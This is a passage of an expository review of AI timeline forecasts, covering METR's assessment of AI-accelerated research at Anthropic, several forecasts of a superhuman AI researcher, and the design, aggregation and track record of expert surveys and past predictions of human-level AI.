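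Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions, and it added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that develops better AI.) So there is good public evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster, weaker evidence that AI is the cause, and almost no evidence that progress will continue unobstructed.

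### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the speed-up that comes from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure they used. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates and for a smaller AI share.

| Growth compared with the earlier rate | If AI causes 80% of the increase | If AI causes 50% |
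|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

A speed-up of 1.7 would be very surprising under the group's model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of one by November 2026 below 4%. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The all-developer figure would put the speed-up just above that range, so the size of the surprise depends on whether Anthropic's index or the wider comparison is the better guide.

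On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will be developed. They used several methods, each of which combines a measured or reported trend with an assumption about the level the trend must reach.

| Method | Trend that supplies the pace | What the endpoint assumes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress, extended in a straight line | How good AI must be at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
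| Labour uplift | Staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up | The uplift that replaces human researchers | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The levels that amount to full automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more uplift each gain in ability brings | The uplift that replaces human researchers | July or December 2027 |
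| Davidson's simple model | Feedback from AI to AI research | That software alone can keep progress accelerating | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulated histories that match a speed-up of 1.7 | The model's existing requirements | February 2027 |

All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would fall short of HLMI, which includes physical work.

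The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent. At least three rely on data from Anthropic or reports by AI company staff, so an error there would shift several dates together. The February date needs the most caution because the group based it only on the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, fewer than one in 25 even in Kokotajlo's version. If such a rare outcome has occurred, the model may be wrong, and the histories they kept may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the histories to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions became slower.

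The estimate of 1.7 could also be wrong. Suppose METR would be ten times as likely to report such a figure if it were true as if it were false. Someone who had sincerely given it a 4% chance should then raise that to only 29%. The authors were willing to go much further, which suggests that they never fully trusted the 4% or that they consider METR's evidence much stronger than this.

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste deserves more weight. It assumes only that the recent pace will continue without further acceleration, whatever caused that pace. Its weak point is the endpoint. In the median simulated history that matches METR's estimate, AI's research taste equalled a typical researcher's by September 2026, but METR's own staff found that none of the evaluations AI had designed for them were useful.

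### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which combines training compute with better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra growth has to come from better methods. At the rates Crox used, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6-fold from training compute and about 3-fold from methods. Doubling the pace means growing 10.7² ≈ 114-fold a year, of which about 32-fold must come from methods. Methods would then have to improve about three times as fast as before, and Cotra's own range is two to three times.

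Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, a simple economic formula gives

pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Cotra's rough estimate is therefore ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a multiple of about twelve.

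This agreement makes the speed-up more believable. But staff estimates have a poor record, and Cotra's tenfold figure depends heavily on the formula. If that figure is right, AI already does most of what the early stages of automation require, and Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of the compounding predicts superintelligence within a year.

### Other causes of the speed-up

Computing power for experiments may also have grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power once AI made them more productive. He uses a formula by Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and Tadepalli puts AI's share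 of the acceleration below half.

METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but higher spending on experiments still could, because a company can increase it without making its main training runs grow faster. Someone could still credit AI with the extra spending, since its help made the spending worthwhile. But the distinction between AI labour and extra spending matters for a forecast, because better AI may keep adding labour at little cost, while a company can shift computing power to experiments only until it has none left to shift.

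A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running page of notes, offers a simpler explanation. Each company's models had a single speedup. OpenAI's began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. If Anthropic's speedup came from the same kind of training a year later, AI assistance may not have contributed much.

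This fits METR's finding that growth has risen much less across all developers than at Anthropic, and the speed-up that Epoch AI found with reasoning models. METR thought that other causes probably influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and it credited AI mainly with sustaining the fast pace. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't rule out nostalgebraist's account. If that account is right, the pace would be high but steady. The straight-line forecast would still hold, but forecasts that rely on growing feedback from AI would lose their support.

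### Bottlenecks and research judgement

Even if AI is speeding up research now, progress may not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research from the conclusion that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the first but only moderately support the second. Better AI adds research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. His test is whether this loop speeds up over time with a fixed amount of computing power.

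Even if AI does a growing share of AI research, development speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the effort each new generation requires. Suppose, for example, that each generation of AI doubles research labour, and that labour and computing power matter equally. With computing power fixed, total effort then rises by a factor of about 1.4 per generation. If the first generation takes 12 months and each one requires 1.2 times as much effort as the last, the second takes about 10 months and development speeds up. If each requires 1.6 times as much, the second takes nearly 14 months and development slows down.

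Davidson argues that the gain at Anthropic already rules out the strictest economic view, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows with it. This holds only if Anthropic didn't also increase its research compute, which Tadepalli disputes. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later, and Davidson had always considered that more likely than an immediate limit. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover them until somebody built larger machines. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast. In the two-stage formula, that would cut 20 years of remaining work to between seven and ten.

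Research judgement is another possible obstacle. The speed-up that METR found concerns well-specified tasks, whereas a research leader must decide which questions are worth months of work. Models still do badly on METR's tests of judgement, so AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still chose the direction of its research. If human attention then became the scarcest resource, faster coding would add less and less to progress. But models' judgement is improving, and a company might make up for mediocre judgement by testing many more ideas if it had enough computing power.

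People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median of 2040 for full automation. By "intelligence explosion", Erdil meant a period of rapid self-improvement that produces AI better than any human expert.

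The 20% is higher than the 10% that Erdil gave in 2025 for human-level AI by 2030, although the two events differ. It is also not far below the bottom of the 35% to 65% range that Lifland and colleagues give for AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028, an earlier deadline. The larger disagreement is about what happens if the feedback turns out to be weak. The wait would then again depend mostly on the remaining distance, which a trend in AI research doesn't measure.

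## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

If no trend measures the remaining distance to human-level AI, forecasters can still ask AI researchers how long they expect it to take. Researchers may know about obstacles that the trends don't show, but they may also just be extending the same trends intuitively, and then a survey adds little.

### The main surveys

In 1973 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that almost none expected human-level systems within 20 years, and that their answers split roughly among 20 years, 50 years and longer.

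Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, using their easier definition of HLMI, a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. Those 29 gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The mean was 2072 because a few very late answers pulled it up.

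Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts leads the largest series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, for which Grace and four colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Grace's team repeated the survey with almost the same questions in 2022 and extended it to six conferences and journals in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of a similar group about an easier target.

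| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Target | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| | | | Full automation of labour | 2138 |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
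| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| | | | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The target in the 2019 survey allows a machine to fail at almost a tenth of all tasks and has no limit on cost, yet researchers' forecast date for it is practically the same as their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If researchers had a definite idea of the remaining distance to human-level AI, they should have expected the easier target sooner.

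The 2023 results did not appear in a journal until 2025, and they are still the latest published in the series. Grace ran another wave in 2024. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but the AI Impacts blog still had no post about them in May 2026. The most recent published forecast dates therefore come from people who answered in October 2023, before reasoning models existed.

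### How three answers become a curve

Nobody in the 2023 survey wrote "2047". Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The other half saw three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and wrote the chance of the event within each. Grace and colleagues then combined the answers in three steps:

1. They fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. This gives the person's probability for every year.
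2. For each year, they averaged the probabilities of all respondents.
3. They found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The average forecast can differ a lot from what most respondents think. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by a certain year at 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then.

Averaging the years directly would be worse, because some people wrote that full automation would never happen, and Grace and colleagues entered such answers as 100 million years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) calculates that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

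Adamczewski also checked how much the method affects the dates. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But using curves that match every point exactly hardly changes the combined result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice of average matters much more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean and pooled the answers about HLMI and full automation with equal weight.

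| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 comes from a minority who think full automation is extremely remote or impossible. Their answers keep the mean probability below 80% for centuries after the date by which most respondents consider full automation nearly certain. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's answers are, so it gives a narrower range of dates. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The same answers can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110.

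### The 69-year gap

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two are nearly the same target. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups answering them can't explain the gap.

The gap matters because it is far larger than most disagreements among forecasters. A government that relies on the HLMI result would prepare for human-level AI within its current staff's careers, while one that relies on the full automation result could leave the problem to their grandchildren's generation. Readers mostly see the earlier HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

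Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap. One is that only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those asked about full automation may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This can explain only part of the gap. The combined forecasts give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 20% chance by 2051. To reduce 50% to 20% on its own, disruption would have to stop progress in 60% of the cases in which AI would otherwise have succeeded.

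Respondents may also have added the time it takes for businesses to adopt AI, even though both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". A phrase like "full automation of labour" makes this an easy mistake. But adoption could account for 69 years only if it were far slower than it was for electricity.

Another possibility is that people think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work. But when the survey asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the largest group of answers was jobs in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77). Few manual jobs fall into those categories, so respondents were probably not thinking mainly about robots' physical limitations.

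The full automation question may have caused much of the gap. Before giving a date, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be automated even later. The HLMI question didn't prompt them to look for the hardest task, so they may have pictured typical tasks and given the date when AI could do those. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so on this explanation 2047 is too early. But thinking of a difficult job could also make people overestimate how long it will take to automate. Showing some respondents the same list of jobs before the HLMI question would reveal how much the list changes their answers, but not which answers are better.

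### Asking for a year or a probability

Forecast dates depend on how the question is asked, even when the event is the same. In 2023, respondents who were given a probability and asked for the number of years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 17 years, while those who were given a number of years and asked for the probability put it at 34. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally.

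The next table gives some of the answers from Adamczewski's analysis before any curve-fitting. 70% of respondents gave answers between the values in the columns on either side of the median.

| Target | Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI | Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI | Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
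| Full automation | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Full automation | Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Full automation | Chance within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The typical researcher gives a 50%, 30% or 2% chance that machines will surpass people at all work within 20 years, depending on how the question is worded. Surveys that use only one form of the question aren't directly comparable with the combined figures. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the form that produces earlier dates. The most cited researchers in their survey expected a wait of about 37 years, which should be compared with the 17 years that this form produced in 2023, not the combined 24. By 2023 the definition of HLMI had also become more demanding, so expectations moved further between the two surveys than the published dates suggest.

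Adamczewski mentions a more radical reading, that expert opinion on these dates is "undefined or unstable". A researcher asked about HLMI may have no date in mind and may make one up based on how the question is worded. Being offered periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, for example, could lead them to think that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait. If researchers have no real estimate, no method of combining their answers can recover one.

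The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. People can have a rough belief and still express it inconsistently, just as someone who judges a distance well in minutes of walking might misjudge it in miles. The form of the question also doesn't always matter. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public when AI would have experiences of its own, and found no significant difference between asking for dates and asking for probabilities. That topic is at least as speculative as HLMI, so vagueness alone doesn't produce the effect.

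Respondents also disagree more than they realise. Only 10% thought their HLMI timeline differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's, yet the middle 70% of answers in the table range from 7 to 50 years. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so an average of 50% would describe almost nobody in either cluster.

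### The 2026 expert panel

The newest large survey asked a different group about a different target. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts on many subjects. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 they answered questions about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

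- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put it at 80%. The panelists then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

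The assumption makes the dates earlier. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after 2050, the date people are likely to quote. The question is also about when the panel will say that AGI has arrived, so an expert who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than for AGI itself.

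AGI in this sense is easier than HLMI in several ways, because it excludes physical work, permits a higher cost and allows failure at a tenth of the tasks in each job. It is harder because the system has to beat very good professionals and be on sale. It is still surprising that experts in 2026 gave it a median date three years later than researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, after some of the fastest progress in the field's history. The two groups differ, so this doesn't show that anyone became more cautious, but the gap makes it hard to believe that both were estimating the same distance.

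The panel's medians hide a lot of uncertainty. An earlier report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), separated the variation in the experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Across all its questions, each accounted for about half of the variation. A better-informed choice of experts could reduce the disagreement, but each chosen expert would still be unsure.

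Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people post and revise predictions, expect AGI much sooner than the expert panel does. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that their median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Metaculus settles its question with specific tests of ability, which a system could pass while still failing at many jobs. This explains some of the difference, but the median date moved 22 years earlier in less than four years without a comparable change in those tests.

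### Who answers, and what they gain

Part of the disagreement between surveys comes from who takes part, since people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to join a survey about when it will come. In one online survey about AI progress in 2025, the forecasters' median date for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that 90% of the forecasters expected it by 2040, and describes them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.

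Grace and colleagues tried harder to avoid this. They wrote to every author they could find, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid each respondent $50. They also compared 369 people who answered with 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Fewer than 8% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the result.

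That figure also means most answers came from people who had not studied the question. The survey took about 16 minutes and paid respondents the same however carefully they answered. It will be many years before anyone can score a forecast for 2047, so respondents lost nothing by guessing.

Surveys of AI researchers have a selection bias no matter how participants are invited, because people who think human-level AI is achievable are more likely to go into AI research. Incentives may also affect what insiders say in public. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. Those leaders see unpublished results, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also raise money from investors who hope that AGI is near.

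### Whether respondents know the distance

Surveys would add information that trends lack if researchers knew which abilities AI was missing and how hard they were to develop. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) came closest to asking about this directly when it surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

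So most respondents believed that something was missing, but we can't infer a date from their answer, because a missing idea could take two years to find or fifty. It is also unclear what would have proved them wrong. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this is scaling up an existing approach or adding a new one.

The changes between surveys suggest that researchers were reacting mainly to the pace of progress. From 2022 to 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Both fell by about 35%, although one was nearly four times as long as the other. This would happen if respondents kept the same estimate of the remaining distance but decided, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, that AI was moving about one and a half times as fast. Their forecasts for individual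 tasks are roughly consistent with this. Cutting a six-year wait by 35% shortens it by about two years, but the surveys were about fourteen months apart, so the expected date becomes only about one year earlier. That was the average shift for the 32 tasks in both surveys, though the shifts varied widely and the dates for 11 of the tasks moved later.

The 24-year forecast for HLMI is also close to the 19 years that Grace and colleagues got by projecting respondents' estimates of past progress in their own areas. HLMI requires every area to reach human level, including the slowest, so respondents who had considered the remaining distance should have expected HLMI to take much longer than human-level performance in a typical area. The similar figures suggest that many respondents extended the pace they knew from their own work.

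The 2026 panel, by contrast, departed from the trend in its longer-range forecasts. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's older estimate. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030, and the median superforecaster, whose prediction for 2026 was almost the same, predicted 2028.

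The experts may have expected progress to slow, which would be a real judgement about obstacles. They may have doubted that METR could measure horizons that long. Or they may have answered the two questions separately, extending the trend for the near one and picking a comfortable year for the distant one. Muehlhauser suspected that this happens with HLMI. When people have no idea how long a technology will take, anything under 10 years feels too soon unless they see a clear path to it, and anything over 50 feels overconfident unless they have a particular obstacle in mind. The computer scientists Michie surveyed already gave answers of 20 and 50 years in 1973.

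Researchers' forecasts do not seem to depend much on how much they know about AI. In the 2023 survey, neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. Where they had gone to university did have a significant effect, with those who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Muehlhauser noticed something similar in conversation. He sometimes changed people's minds about a point that seemed to support their timeline, but the timeline hardly moved. He concluded that the point may never have been the reason for the timeline, and suspected the same of his own forecasts.

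### Shared information and the case for averaging

Surveys, prediction sites and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are less independent than they look, though Sarma and colleagues treat them as independent and think their agreement strengthens the signal. Muehlhauser noted in 2016 that experts' dates agreed closely with Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations of computing power, but that the experts had probably known those extrapolations for years. Today's panelists read about METR's time horizons, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks them about time horizons in the same survey as AGI. A misleading chart can therefore shift the experts, the prediction sites and the models at once.

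The best defence of surveys is that a group can be accurate even when its members are not. Grace accepts that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average, since their answers differ so much, but points out that the average of their answers could still be accurate. The classic example is a crowd at an English livestock fair in 1906, whose guesses at the weight of an ox were collectively almost exactly right.

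Averaging works by cancelling errors in opposite directions, so it removes individual errors but not shared ones:

squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (individual error)² ÷ number of people

Suppose that each researcher's forecast has an independent error, typically 30 years, and that all the forecasts share a further error of 15 years in the same direction. The average of ten forecasts would typically miss by about 18 years, and the average of 1,714, the number of people who answered the HLMI question in 2023, would still miss by about 15. The people who guessed the ox's weight at the fair had all seen the ox and had no shared reason to overestimate it. AI researchers can't look at the finished machine, and they share the same training, news and survey wording, which could push their forecasts in the same direction.

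Superforecasters have learned to avoid common mistakes in judgement, so they might forecast AI better than experts do. But their record comes from questions that resolved within a few years, and they have made some of the same errors about AI as the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks.

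Grace also argues that, since policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, the stated guesses of thousands of researchers are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This is a reasonable argument for running surveys and using them as rough estimates, as Grace does, but not for relying on a particular year. Repeating the same questions is also useful because, if the wording distorts every wave in much the same way, the surveys can still show when opinion changes, as it did in 2023, even if neither the old date nor the new one is right.

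## How past date predictions turned out

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was too early. None could have turned out too late, because human-level AI doesn't exist yet. Predictions about single abilities, such as winning at poker or proving theorems, can turn out too early or too late, and many recent ones were too late.

### The early predictions

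Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take on the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected such machines in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

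In a companion to his study of timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) traced such predictions to their original texts and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service or some kinds of problem solving, so he may not have meant human-level AI. The boldest prediction comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which attributed to Minsky the claim that a machine would have an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, was far more cautious, saying in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

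Ordinary researchers were less optimistic than Simon, but most of them still predicted too early a date. In the 1972 poll that Michie published, 27% of the computer scientists expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. Both periods had ended by 2022. The rest expected a longer wait and could still be right.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. The popular story that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI within a couple of decades therefore fits the period from 1956 to 1973 much better than the years after it.

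### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) tried to study the record as a whole. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group's predictions. If someone had predicted partial AI or superintelligence instead of human-level AI, he used that date unchanged.

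The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of these, 21 expert and 13 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had predicted a similar range of times until human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no special skill and that recent predictions might share the errors of the failed ones.

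A popular theory holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time for it to save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the author's expected death, so the theory fits the data poorly. Lack of feedback is a better explanation for poor predictions. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait most of a career to find out.

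The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that records the method behind each prediction, where 62 entries read "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who made them.

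| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, and AGI researchers are the most optimistic. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict that human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away in every group except the outsiders, but the data are sparse and the predictions aren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

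The cluster suggests that the predictions depend little on how far AI has come, which would make them poor evidence of the remaining distance. It doesn't show that any particular prediction is wrong. If people in every decade say "20 years", those who say it 20 years before human-level AI arrives will be right.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates the size of two biases towards early dates. Optimists are more likely to become AI experts, which might make the median prediction around two decades earlier. People are also more likely to publish an early date than a late one, which might make it less than a decade earlier. Both figures are guesses. AI Impacts considers most of the other reasons for distrusting AI predictions weak.

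### Milestones in the Grace surveys

Researchers in Grace's surveys also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and many of those dates have passed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 predictions against events up to 2023. For some of the milestones, the table shows the median date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of success. It also includes events after Alexander's review.

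| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
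| Prove theorems as hard as those in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by November 2026 |

The Putnam date is inferred from AI's later success on much harder problems. The laundry entry relies on the debate in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, where Erdil predicted that robots would be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

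In 2023 the 2016 forecasts looked good. By Alexander's count, six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later, and the history essay had come in the predicted year. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years. They predicted 2027 for poker, which a program had mastered three years before the survey.

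Grading these milestones involves judgement. Alexander counts speech transcription and building a 3D scene from video as achieved when he scores the 2016 answers, but not when he scores the 2022 answers. Even so, the dates predicted in 2022 were clearly too late.

A preference for round numbers may explain both the good results and the bad ones. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. Alexander suspects that people pick a wait that sounds right for a hard but possible task, whatever the year. If so, their predictions will look accurate whenever that wait happens to match the real one. The surveys were six years apart, and the typical date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date (no change) and keeping the same wait (six years later).

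The order in which AI reached the milestones is a better test of whether researchers knew the relative distances. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. For example, in 2022 they expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI would reach, but people were still beating AI at the game in 2023.

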